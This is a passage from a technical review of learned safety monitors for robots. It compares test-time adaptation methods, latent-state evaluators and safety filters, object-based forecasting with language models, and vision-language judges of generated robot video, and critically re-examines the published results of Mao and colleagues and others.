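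*Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method may not preserve structure in the data beyond these covariances. The method could miss the inverted colours in some forecasts. If the features were pixel values from 0 to 1, inversion would replace each value p with 1 − p and leave every covariance unchanged, so the loss would be zero. The covariances of features from later layers wouldn't stay exactly the same, but the example shows that a small loss doesn't guarantee similar images.

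*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) replaces the fixed formula with a second classifier that learns to tell source features from target features. A "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of this classifier's gradient before it reaches the early layers, so those layers learn features that make the two kinds of image harder to tell apart. The ordinary classification loss keeps the features useful for the verdict.

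This approach, DANN, follows from the domain-adaptation bound discussed earlier. Ganin and colleagues note that it can succeed only if a single classifier can do well on both kinds of image. Matching features can also cause errors when the share of unsafe scenes differs between camera frames and forecasts. Suppose half of the camera frames are unsafe, as in the balanced training data of Mao and colleagues, but 70% of long-horizon forecasts are unsafe. If the features match perfectly and the evaluator is accurate on camera frames, it will label half of the forecasts unsafe, so at least 20% of all forecasts will be unsafe scenes that it labels safe.

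### Tent

Both of these methods need the labelled source images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt a trained classifier during use, with only the incoming images. They minimise the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The justification is that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often.

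Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which hold less than 1% of its parameters. Each of these layers subtracts a feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Tent recalculates the mean and standard deviation from each batch of new images and takes a gradient step on the scale and shift to lower the average entropy of the network's predictions for that batch.

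On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption such as noise, blur and fog, Tent reduced the error rate at the highest severity from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating the means and standard deviations without minimising entropy reduced it to 17.3%. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

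Tent is poorly suited to a live safety monitor because consecutive forecasts show nearly the same scene. If the car is on the grass in every image of a batch, subtracting the batch's mean can remove the feature that distinguishes grass from track. Mao and colleagues also list no normalisation layers in their image evaluator, so Tent in its original form would have nothing to update.

### MEMO, one image at a time

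Tent needs a batch because minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to become certain of whichever class is already ahead. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, create a batch from one image by altering it in several ways. Mao and colleagues apply this method to forecast images. If v is now the evaluator's probability of "safe" and θ stands for its parameters, the steps are:

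1. Make B randomly altered copies of the forecast, a₁(ŷ), …, a_B(ŷ).
2. Run the evaluator on each copy and average the results: p̄ = (1/B) Σ v(aᵢ(ŷ)).
3. Compute the entropy of the average: H = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄).
4. Take one gradient step to lower it: θ⁺ = θ − η∇H, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Classify the unaltered forecast with the new parameters θ⁺.

Mao and colleagues use seven kinds of alteration. Two adjust the contrast, and three rotate, shear or shift the image. The others are posterisation, which reduces the number of brightness levels, and solarisation, which inverts the brighter pixels.

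Suppose the evaluator gives two copies of an image safe-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The average is 0.65, and its entropy is about 0.647 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 0.693 at a probability of 0.5. Raising the average from 0.65 lowers the entropy, so the step pushes both copies towards "safe". It pushes harder on the 0.4 copy, because a probability near 0.5 changes more for the same change in the network's output. The calculation doesn't use the true state of the scene, so the step pushes towards "safe" even if the picture shows the car on the grass.

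MEMO averages the copies' predictions before computing entropy, so its loss is lowest only when the copies agree. Tent's loss would take the entropy of each copy's prediction separately. Minimizing it would push 0.9 up to 1 and 0.4 down to 0, leaving the evaluator certain of opposite verdicts on the same scene.

### Results on forecast images

The table shows the adapted image evaluator's scores on the three test sets described earlier. The change from the unadapted evaluator, in percentage points, is in brackets.

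| System | Measure | Normal | Mixed | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | F1 score | 97.13% (−2.43) | 91.34% (+13.11) | 81.65% (+17.71) |
| Racing car | False positive rate | 0.62% (+0.20) | 4.37% (−19.16) | 7.07% (−45.71) |
| Cart pole | F1 score | 99.06% (−0.60) | 96.62% (+5.57) | 76.52% (+9.31) |
| Cart pole | False positive rate | 1.34% (+0.81) | 10.03% (+0.15) | 16.72% (−4.79) |
| Donkey car | F1 score | 96.05% (−0.15) | 95.97% (+1.54) | 94.14% (+1.11) |
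| Donkey car | False positive rate | 3.21% (+0.52) | 5.42% (−0.63) | 9.15% (−9.10) |

After adaptation, the evaluator missed about 1 in 14 of the unsafe scenes in the racing car's shifted forecasts, down from slightly more than half. If the set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenes, the scores imply false alarms on about 26% of the safe scenes, compared with 28% before adaptation, so the evaluator probably didn't improve by labelling nearly everything unsafe.

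The improvement on the cart pole was much smaller. The adapted evaluator still missed about 1 in 6 unsafe scenes in the shifted set. In the mixed set, its false positive rate of 10.03% was no better than the 9.88% without adaptation, and worse than the 7.69% of an evaluator that judges latent states. Its F1 score still rose, because it flagged fewer safe scenes as unsafe. On the donkey car's mixed set, the latent evaluator also had a slightly lower false positive rate (5.32% against 5.42%), although the difference is less than one image. The adapted evaluator had the highest F1 scores on the shifted and mixed sets but not always the lowest false positive rates, so Mao and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperforms the other two there holds only for F1.

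Adaptation made the evaluator slightly worse on normal images. The largest drop in F1 was 2.4 points, on the racing car, and the false positive rate on the cart pole rose from 0.53% to 1.34%. That rate is still low, but the decline matters if the monitor also judges current camera frames or if many forecasts are nearly undistorted.

### Is the gradient step necessary?

With two classes, MEMO pushes the evaluator towards whichever verdict the copies favour on average. A simpler method would use that average as the verdict and leave the parameters unchanged. Mao and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the gradient step.

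Zhang and colleagues compared averaging alone with MEMO on photographs. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error rate was 22.5% without any correction, 19.9% with averaging alone and 19.6% with MEMO, so the gradient step added very little. On larger images with similar corruptions, a robust vision transformer had an error score of 49.4, which averaging raised to 53.0 and MEMO lowered to 40.6. The racing-car evaluator is more like the CIFAR-10 network, because both process small images and neither has the batch-normalisation layers that MEMO can also adjust. However, the forecasts it evaluates are distorted in different ways from these photographs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

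### Alterations that change the label

MEMO assumes that every copy has the same correct label as the original. Mao and colleagues say that their alterations preserve the content of the image. This is reasonable for changes in contrast, but less so for rotation, shear and translation when safety depends on an angle or a position. The following examples come from analysing the geometry, not from experiments.

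A horizontal shear moves each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height, which tilts the pole but leaves the cart's track level. A shear of 0.1 in one direction makes a pole leaning 2 degrees appear to lean 7.7 degrees, beyond the 6-degree limit. A pole leaning 7 degrees appears to lean either 12.6 or 1.3 degrees, depending on the direction, so one copy shows an unsafe pole and the other a safe one. A pole leaning 5 degrees also produces one copy of each kind. The copies therefore carry little information about which side of the limit the original is on. Poles far from the limit don't have this problem, so the shear mainly affects the cases that are already hardest to judge.

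Rotation is less clear-cut because it changes the pole's angle to the edge of the image but not its angle to the cart, and an evaluator trained only on level images could rely on either angle. Translation affects the two cars differently. The racing car is drawn from above, so a shift moves the car and the track together, and a person would give the same label. But an evaluator that relies on the ground at the car's usual position would use the wrong part of the image. The donkey car's images come from its own camera, so a sideways shift can look like a different position in the lane.

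This might explain why adaptation reduced missed dangers least on the cart pole, where safety depends on the pole's angle. A developer could test this explanation by removing the three geometric alterations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their usual alterations with random crops and flips, the average error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 19.6% to 20.2%, so the method doesn't depend on one particular set of alterations. But crops and flips are also geometric, so the experiment doesn't show whether changes in contrast alone would be enough.

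### Confident mistakes

Entropy minimisation does little to correct a mistake that the evaluator makes with high confidence. If the average predicted probability of "safe" is 0.99, the entropy is close to zero, and the small remaining gradient pushes the prediction further towards "safe". The clean upright pole from the earlier example is such a case, since all its copies are likely to look safe.

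Lower entropy also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two shortcuts that reduce entropy without improving the classifier. One is to enlarge all the network's output scores. Doubling them would raise a 0.65 probability of "safe" to about 0.78 and lower the entropy from 0.647 to 0.53, making the evaluator appear more certain without changing any verdict. The other is to move every prediction towards one dominant class. The paper finds that the risk of these shortcuts is greater with weaker networks, whose entropy gradients are less reliable. That is a concern for forecasts, since an evaluator needs adaptation most when its verdicts are poor.

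### Collapse

In model collapse, every prediction moves to the same class, which for a safety monitor could mean labelling everything safe. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace it to a bias that exists before adaptation begins. A shift in the images moves some members of one class across the classifier's decision boundary. Entropy minimisation then makes the classifier more certain of these wrong predictions and moves more of the uncertain images into the same class.

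In their example, a network sorts images into two classes, as a safety evaluator does. They trained it to recognise tumours in tissue images from one hospital, then adapted it to images from other hospitals. About half of the images from the other hospitals showed tumours.

| New hospital | Truly normal | Labelled normal before adaptation | Labelled normal after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
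| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Adaptation corrected most of the moderate bias, but when the bias was severe it produced a classifier that missed every tumour. If the racing car's shifted set is half safe, the unadapted evaluator labels about 62% of it safe, which is close to the bias at Hospital 4. A worse forecaster or a longer horizon could produce a stronger bias.

Nielen and colleagues propose dividing each image's entropy by how often the classifier predicts that image's class, so that both classes have equal influence on the update. This prevented collapse in their tests. In ordinary driving, however, a safety monitor may correctly label 98% of forecasts safe. Each "unsafe" verdict would then count 49 times as much as each "safe" one, and a few false alarms could dominate the update. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) instead excludes high-entropy images from the updates and adds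 other measures to keep the network stable. The evaluator must still judge the excluded images, which are the ones it is least sure about.

Test-time adaptation can improve accuracy without collapsing. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested Tent and two related methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, and none of the methods collapsed during a continuous run of 256 batches. Each method did reduce accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus where the original network was already at least 90% accurate. Mao and colleagues also found losses on normal images, which fits this pattern. But CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, while a robot may see only safe scenes for long periods,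 so these methods may still collapse on a robot.

MEMO limits the risk by treating each image independently, so errors can't build up across images. When Zhang and colleagues let the changes accumulate in preliminary tests, the network tended to predict the same class for every input with complete confidence. But starting afresh also prevents the evaluator from learning from earlier forecasts with the same distortion. On the larger corrupted images, MEMO lowered a standard network's error score from 76.7 to 69.9, while Tent, which kept adapting throughout the test, lowered it to 54.4.

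In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) regard adaptation as a temporary solution, since a model may eventually degrade so far that developers have to retrain it. They combine adaptation with a statistical check that estimates the model's performance without labels and raises an alert when performance falls below a set standard.

### Computing time, and adapting in advance

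MEMO must create the copies, evaluate them and compute a gradient before each verdict. With a standard image network on one graphics processor, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies and 0.10 seconds with four. When there were many copies, creating them one after another took most of the time, so parallel processing should help considerably. The racing-car evaluator is much smaller and would be faster. But a planner that compares 100 candidate action sequences needs at least 100 verdicts for each decision, which would take 10 seconds at 0.10 seconds each.

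Developers could avoid this delay by adapting the evaluator before the robot uses it. They could apply Deep CORAL, DANN or a version of Tent to forecasts made from stored recordings. They could then freeze the evaluator and measure its false positive rate on a few hundred hand-labelled forecasts, to catch a collapse before it causes harm. Mao and colleagues chose MEMO partly because it needs no source data during adaptation, but a developer who trained the evaluator usually still has that data. Their experiments compare MEMO only with unadapted evaluators, so it is unknown whether adapting in advance would work better on forecasts.

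## Judging latent states or objects instead of images

Test-time adaptation is meant to make the evaluator work on decoded images, but a monitor can also skip the decoding. In a composite predictor, the forecaster outputs a latent state, and the decoder turns it into an image only because the evaluator takes images as input. An evaluator trained on latent states can judge the forecast directly, which avoids the decoder's blur and inverted colours.

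The latent state contains all the information the image has about the outcome, because the decoder computes the image from the latent state alone. A latent evaluator could in principle run the decoder and then an image evaluator, so the best possible latent evaluator is at least as accurate as the best possible image evaluator. A latent evaluator trained on limited data may still be less accurate. People also can't label a latent state of 32 numbers by looking at it, as they can an image, and the evaluator needs retraining whenever the encoder changes, because the numbers then mean something different.

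### Latent evaluators on distorted forecasts

In 2025, Mao and colleagues ran a latent evaluator on the three test sets described earlier. The table shows its scores, with the percentage-point difference from the unadapted image evaluator in brackets.

| System | Measure | Normal | Mixed | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | F1 score | 98.79% (−0.77) | 80.27% (+2.04) | 65.73% (+1.79) |
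| Racing car | False positive rate | 2.15% (+1.73) | 19.62% (−3.91) | 30.82% (−21.96) |
| Cart pole | F1 score | 99.67% (+0.01) | 89.33% (−1.72) | 69.14% (+1.93) |
| Cart pole | False positive rate | 0.61% (+0.08) | 7.69% (−2.19) | 18.34% (−3.17) |
| Donkey car | F1 score | 97.19% (+0.99) | 94.70% (+0.27) | 92.21% (−0.82) |
| Donkey car | False positive rate | 3.05% (+0.36) | 5.32% (−0.73) | 11.97% (−6.28) |

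Mao and colleagues conclude that latent evaluators outperform image evaluators on both F1 score and false positive rate. The latent evaluator did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons, in one case by 0.01 points. The image evaluator had the lower false positive rate on normal images in all three systems, and the higher F1 score on the racing car's normal images, the cart pole's mixed images and the donkey car's shifted images.

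The latent evaluator missed fewer dangers in every mixed and shifted set, but the difference was large only for the racing car. On the cart pole's shifted set, the 3.17-point difference amounts to about eight images if half of the set is unsafe. On the donkey car, the 6.28-point difference amounts to at most 14 images.

Even on the racing car, the latent evaluator improves partly because it answers "unsafe" more often. If half of the shifted set is safe, the scores imply that false alarms rose from about 28% of safe scenes to 36%, while missed dangers, which the false positive rate measures, fell from 53% of unsafe scenes to 31%. Overall accuracy then rises from about 60% to 67%, so the latent evaluator is better, but the gain is smaller than the drop in the false positive rate. The image evaluator adapted with MEMO beat the latent evaluator on both measures in all three shifted sets.

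The 2025 paper describes the test sets as images and doesn't specify whether the latent evaluator received the forecaster's latent states or a fresh encoding of the decoded images. If it received re-encoded images, the decoder's distortions still affected its input, so the experiment understates the benefit of skipping the decoder.

### Why the shift survives without a decoder

A latent evaluator normally learns from encoded camera frames, because those have labels, and then judges forecasts. The two can differ even when no image is involved. A forecaster trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible futures, and averages vary less than the futures themselves. For one number z in the latent state, the best such forecast ẑ satisfies

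Var(ẑ) = Var(z) − E[Var(z | past)].

Suppose z measures the pole's lean in units of 6 degrees, so the pole is unsafe when z is above 1 or below −1. If z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 32% of frames are unsafe. If the past frames explain half of the variance in z and the forecasts are also normally distributed, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.71, and only 16% fall outside the safe range. An evaluator that makes no mistakes on encoded frames will therefore miss at least half of the unsafe outcomes.

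A latent evaluator that has learned where upright poles lie will also fail in the cart-pole example with two equally likely falls, because it will classify the midpoint between them as safe. Training the evaluator on forecast latent states, as *ContactGuard* does, would let it learn a stricter limit in the first example but wouldn't solve the second.

World models in the style of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn to act inside a world model, have two versions of each latent state. The transition model predicts the next state, called the prior, from the current state and action. When the camera image arrives, the encoder combines it with the prior to produce a corrected state, called the posterior. Failure classifiers usually learn from posteriors because each one corresponds to a labelled image. When the model forecasts future states, there are no images to correct them, so the classifier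 has to judge priors.

Training pulls priors and posteriors together, but they can't match when the image would reveal something new. For example, if a robot's bump topples a block half the time, the posterior after a bump represents either a standing block or a fallen one, while the prior has to cover both. A model that samples from its prior can still produce one state or the other, and either resembles what the classifier was trained on. A model trained with squared error to output a single prediction produces a mixture of the two, which was not in the classifier's training data.

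Sampling helps only if the transition model gives each future roughly the right probability. Over several steps, the model predicts each prior from the previous one, so errors can compound as they do with forecast images.

A latent evaluator is harder to adapt during use than an image evaluator. MEMO relies on altering an image in ways that don't change its label, such as changing the contrast, and there is no obvious equivalent for 32 latent numbers. Mao and colleagues suggest latent adaptation as future work.

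### Latent safety filters

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a latent failure classifier to decide when to override a robot's actions. This safety filter is meant for failures that are easy to see but hard to define with a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

The classifier gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), positive for safe and negative for failure. The training loss is max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for a state encoded from a safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for a state encoded from an unsafe image. The loss reaches zero once each score is at least δ from zero on the correct side.

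This score covers only the present moment, but a robot may already be unable to avoid a failure that hasn't happened yet. The filter therefore learns a second function,

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(ẑ′)]},

where ẑ′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for action a. Suppose the current state scores 0.5 and the robot has two possible actions, leading to states with values of −0.2 and 0.3. Then V = min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3, since the robot can choose the better action. If the values were −0.2 and −0.4, V would be −0.2, which means that the robot will fail whatever it does, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. In practice the filter learns an approximation that gives less weight to later steps.

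Before each action, the filter predicts the next latent state and looks up its value. If the value is above a threshold, the robot proceeds. Otherwise a safety policy takes over and picks the action with the highest value. Unlike the racing-car monitor, the filter has no fixed horizon.

The formula avoids the mistake in the cart-pole example by averaging the values of sampled futures instead of evaluating their average. The two possible falls each have a negative value, so the mean of those values is also negative. Averaging doesn't help when the world model makes only one prediction, as in the version that Nakamura and colleagues used on a physical robot. That version uses DINO-WM, a world model trained on squared error.

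The first test of the filter used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. This system is simple enough that the correct answer can be computed on a grid. The table compares the latent filter, which receives an image and the car's heading, with a filter trained on the car's true state.

| Measure | Latent filter | Filter with the true state |
|---|---|---|
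| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Unsafe states labelled safe | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Safe states labelled unsafe | 2.7% | 1.0% |

The second and third rows follow from the paper's counts. The latent filter missed fewer unsafe states, although it had less information. But it judged states encoded from camera images, so its F1 score of 0.984 doesn't measure accuracy on forecasts. Forecasts affected the result only during training, when the value function learned from imagined runs. Nakamura and colleagues started each of these runs from an encoded recording and stopped it after 25 steps, to keep the latent states close to familiar ones.

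They also trained a world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. Because the data contained no right turns, the filter wrongly labelled states as unsafe when the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. A world model trained without examples of a particular danger could instead lead the filter to label unsafe states as safe.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block in all the others. In one unsafe run, the value function detected the problem at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier detected it only at step 28, when they had fallen.

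The physical arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets. The researchers recorded 1,300 runs, including 150 with spills, and labelled the images by hand. They then paired the filter with a policy that had learned a bad grasp. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a drop from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15. Three of those four runs spilled less than 5% of the sweets.

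These tests show that latent filters can prevent failures, but they don't measure how often the classifier misreads a predicted state, because a spill could also result from a wrong forecast or a poor safety policy. Nakamura and colleagues write that even an optimal solution would provide assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Later filters also intervene when the world model's predictions are uncertain.

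### Whether the latent state contains enough information

In 2023, Mao and colleagues reported that latent evaluators performed particularly badly. They gave no scores, and concluded that the latent states had not preserved safety information.

Other figures in the 2023 paper suggest that the latent states kept most of the information the evaluator needed. The appendix lists an accuracy of 96.8% for the racing car's autoencoder, apparently the image evaluator's accuracy on redrawn frames, compared with 99.7% on camera frames. For the cart pole, the figures are 97.6% and 98.8%. A redrawn frame contains only what the latent state kept, so a latent evaluator with enough training should have reached at least 96.8% on encoded racing frames. The poor results therefore more likely came from how the evaluator learned or from the forecast states it had to judge. The 2025 latent evaluator, a small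 LSTM, reached an F1 score of 98.8% on normal racing-car images.

Even with high average accuracy, the latent state could be least reliable in the cases that decide safety, for example if the 3% of redrawn frames that the evaluator got wrong mostly showed the car at the edge of the track. Mao and colleagues tried to preserve the information needed for these cases with the additional training term described earlier, which penalises wrong verdicts on redrawn frames. The term didn't improve accuracy, which was 96.7% with it and 96.8% without it on the racing car, and 97.2% with it and 97.6% without it on the cart pole.

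In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five encoders that other researchers had trained on large image collections. The four simulated test tasks included following a car in traffic and placing an apple in a bowl. For each encoder, they measured how well a failure classifier tracked the distance to danger, or the failure label where the simulator gave no distance. They also tested whether a safety filter built on the encoder prevented collisions.

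Without further training, these encoders did no better than one trained for the specific task, and sometimes did worse. Fine-tuning them while training the safety filter substantially improved collision avoidance. A general-purpose encoder may therefore capture a scene well without making the safety-relevant details easy for a filter to use. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, was the most consistent across the tasks.

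No encoder can recover what the camera didn't record. Nakamura and colleagues point out that their robot can't see where the sweets are inside the bag.

### Forecasting objects and applying a rule

A forecast can also consist of positions that a person can read. In 2024, Mao and colleagues built a system of this kind from two general-purpose models, without training either of them on the task. It works in four steps:

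1. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images, divides each recent frame into objects.
2. The system computes each object's centre and drops objects that haven't moved.
3. A language model receives the remaining positions and the actions as text, and returns the next positions as a list.
4. A fixed rule decides whether those positions are safe.

For the cart pole, the rule calculates the pole's angle from the centres of the cart and the pole, and counts any angle under 45 degrees as safe. The other experiments use a much stricter limit of 6 degrees. For the lunar lander, the craft's horizontal position has to stay between 8 and 12 on a scale of 0 to 20.

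A rule has no training images for distorted forecasts to differ from. If the objects are identified correctly, its verdict V therefore always matches the depicted safety D, and any errors come from forecasts that misrepresent the outcome.

Mao and colleagues also propose a way to measure those errors. If ω[i][j] is 1 for pixels that belong to an object and 0 elsewhere, the object's centre has the horizontal coordinate

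xᶜ = Σ j ω[i][j] / Σ ω[i][j],

where the sums run over all rows i and columns j, and the vertical coordinate replaces j with i. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pixels in the whole image, which is presumably a slip because the result would then depend on the object's size. The centroid distance is the distance between an object's forecast centre and its true centre.

Centroid distance measures how far a forecast misplaces an object, which squared pixel error can miss. For example, a car might occupy 12 pixels of a 4,096-pixel frame and differ from its background by 0.5. If the forecast car doesn't overlap the true one, 24 pixels are wrong, and the mean squared error is 24 × 0.5² / 4,096, or about 0.0015. That error is the same whether the car is 4 or 40 pixels from its true position, while the centroid distance rises from 4 to 40.

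The language models in the experiments, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. On the lunar lander, a conventional world model with an image evaluator labelled everything safe, so its false positive rate (the share of unsafe cases labelled safe) was 100% at every horizon. With four past frames, the GPT-3.5 system kept this rate below 1% at all six horizons. But its F1 score fell from 95% at 10 steps to 59% at 60, because it raised many false alarms.

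On the cart pole, the language models missed most of the dangers at longer horizons. The table gives false positive rates for falling poles with eight past frames. The second and third systems use the same object positions as the language models but forecast them with small networks trained on 30,000 recorded sequences.

| Forecasting method | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional world model | 6.7% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
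| Objects, feed-forward network | 8.3% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Objects, LSTM | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Objects, GPT-3.5 | 23.8% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
| Objects, Gemma 7B | 70.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Object positions were therefore good enough to predict most falls on the cart pole, and the language model's forecast was the weak component. On the lander, however, the trained networks never labelled a safe case correctly.

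A smaller position error doesn't guarantee better safety verdicts either. At 30 steps, the average error in the falling pole's angle was about 36 degrees for both GPT-3.5 and the feed-forward network, but GPT-3.5 missed 90% of the dangers and the network missed 17%. An error hides the danger if it makes a falling pole look upright, but not if it is equally large in the other direction.

The centroid distance is also undefined for any object without a counterpart, as when a forecast erases an obstacle or shows two cars instead of one. Mao and colleagues' system can't create such errors by decoding, because it builds its forecast images by moving objects in the latest camera frame. For the same reason, it can't forecast an obstacle that hasn't come into view.

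The second step introduces another risk. A parked car doesn't move, so the system would leave it out of the language model's input, and the model would forecast the other objects as if the car weren't there. Spilled liquid would also be difficult, because the position of its centre is a poor indicator of whether it has left the container.

### Do composite predictors really beat monolithic ones?

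A monolithic predictor avoids the distribution shift from forecasting, but evidence is mixed on whether this makes it more accurate. Mao and colleagues found monolithic predictors better in 2023 and composite ones better in 2025.

The 2025 results cover three systems at three horizons each, with four composite and four monolithic predictors. A composite predictor had the highest F1 score in four of the nine cases, a monolithic predictor had the highest in one, and the other four were ties. Two of the ties are between the same pair of predictors on the donkey car, at 60 and 90 steps. The pair's F1 scores match to two decimal places at both horizons, although their false positive rates differ. That would be an unusual coincidence, so a copying error is possible. A composite predictor had the lowest false positive rate in eight of the nine cases.

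Comparing the best of each type mixes the effect of forecasting with the effect of the network used. An LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer each appear in both forms, so comparing the two forms of each network at every horizon gives nine comparisons per system.

| System | Composite has higher F1 score | Composite has lower false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 1 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
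| Cart pole | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Donkey car | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

On the racing car, in both 2023 and 2025, composite predictors had lower F1 scores but fewer false positives (missed dangers) than monolithic predictors with the same network. The exception was the 2025 composite predictor with the codebook encoder, which has no monolithic counterpart. Its F1 score was 9 to 13 points above that of the composite transformer with an ordinary encoder. Its false positive rate was no lower (18.2% against 17.1% at 60 steps, and 35.7% for both at 180), so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

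Mao and colleagues also say that monolithic predictors get worse faster than composite ones as the horizon grows. Only the donkey car results clearly support this. From the shortest horizon to the longest, the average F1 score there fell by 13.4 points for monolithic predictors and 10.3 for composite ones. On the cart pole, both types lost about 10 points. On the racing car, composite predictors lost 17.5 points and monolithic ones lost 12.9.

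The two papers' LSTM results show where the change occurred. The ranges for 2023 cover different evaluators and training sets.

| System and predictor | F1 score, 2023 | F1 score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, k = 180, monolithic | 71–75% | 75% |
| Racing car, k = 180, composite | 38–64% | 74% |
| Cart pole, monolithic | 85–87% (k = 27) | 86% (k = 30) |
| Cart pole, composite | 22–71% (k = 27) | 88% (k = 30) |

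The composite predictors caught up with the monolithic ones, which hardly changed. The composite latent predictor of 2023 decoded its forecast before judging it, while the one defined in 2025 judges the latent states directly. The improvement is consistent with decoding having caused much of the earlier loss, but it doesn't prove this, because the researchers also changed other parts of the pipeline and neither paper compares the same forecaster with and without a decoder.

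Small differences in these tables may be due to chance, including some of the wins in the paired comparison. The 2025 tables don't include standard deviations, but in 2023, the F1 scores of composite predictors on the racing car at 180 steps had standard deviations of 5 to 24 points across controllers and resampled data.

Tabbara and colleagues compared similar alternatives inside a safety filter. In one version, a network scores the current latent state and the proposed action directly. In the other, the world model predicts the next latent state and the network scores that. They found that the prediction is likely to help when the encoder is well suited to learning a world model, and that the direct score is preferable otherwise. This advice conflicts with their finding that fine-tuning the encoder improves collision avoidance, because fine-tuning changes the latent states and the existing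 world model no longer works with them. The developer then has to use the direct score or retrain the world model.

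## Vision-language models as judges of generated robot video

The racing-car evaluator only has to tell whether a car is on a track. Newer robot policies follow written instructions, and a separate evaluator for each instruction would need its own labelled training images. Developers therefore often use a vision-language model as the evaluator, or judge. In the policy tests described earlier, the model receives the written task and frames from the generated video, and decides whether the robot succeeded.

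A vision-language judge needs no labelled images of the task, but it still has to interpret generated frames, in which objects may lose their shape or vanish. These judges also mostly assess task success rather than safety. If a robot puts a cup on a plate but knocks over a glass on the way, a judge that checks only the task will report a success.

### Faithful video and successful video

A judge can assess whether a video shows success or whether it is faithful, meaning that the real robot would have done the same thing from the same starting point. The judge can assess success, like depicted safety, from the video alone, but it needs a real run for comparison to assess faithfulness. Without one, it can check only whether the video is plausible, for example whether objects keep their shape and stay still until something moves them. A generated gripper that closes around a cup looks plausible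 even if the real gripper would have missed.

A verdict of "success" can be right even when the video is unfaithful. For example, the cup might change colour on its way to the plate in the generated video, but the real robot also puts the cup on the plate.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, use a scale that covers both aspects. Human annotators compare each generated run with a real one.

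| Score | Same outcome as the real run? | Quality of the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Low |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Low |

The annotators scored complete runs of about 20 to 30 generated segments each, so the study's 324,000 segments correspond to between 11,000 and 16,000 runs. Three annotators scored each run, and a fourth made spot checks. Ma and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a world model's value for testing policies depends more on how well it follows the robot's actions over a long run than on short-term realism.

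A run with a score of 1 is the most misleading, because the video looks stable but shows the wrong outcome. An average score can hide such runs. A world model that scores 3 on half of its runs and 1 on the other half gets half of the outcomes wrong, but has the same average as one that always scores 2 and gets every outcome right. The scale also gives the same score to a real failure that the world model shows as a success and to a real success that it shows as a failure. A safety test would have to count these separately.

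### How WorldGym turns an artefact into a success

WorldGym is the later name of the evaluation method that Quevedo and colleagues introduced in 2025. It works as follows:

1. The world model and the policy start from one real camera frame, and the policy also receives the written task.
2. The policy chooses an action, and the world model generates the frames that follow.
3. The policy receives the newest generated frame and chooses again, until the run ends.
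4. GPT-4o receives a selection of the frames with the task description, and answers whether the robot succeeded.
5. The share of "yes" answers over many runs is the policy's estimated success rate.

The policy reacts to generated frames, so one error in the video can lead to a false success. Suppose the policy closes the gripper 2 centimetres to the side of a cup. A world model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may draw the cup in the gripper anyway. In response to that frame, the policy moves the gripper to the plate and opens it. The judge correctly reports that the video shows a cup on a plate, but the real gripper would have reached the plate empty. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* describes this as world models "self-correcting" failures into false positives.

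Quevedo and colleagues tested the judge mainly on recorded video. GPT-4o recognised 95% of successful runs in LIBERO, a hand-built robot simulator, and 81% of successful runs by real robots, and it rarely labelled a failure as a success. These figures are weak evidence of its accuracy on generated video, for the same reason that the racing-car evaluator's 99.7% accuracy was weak evidence of its performance on distorted forecasts.

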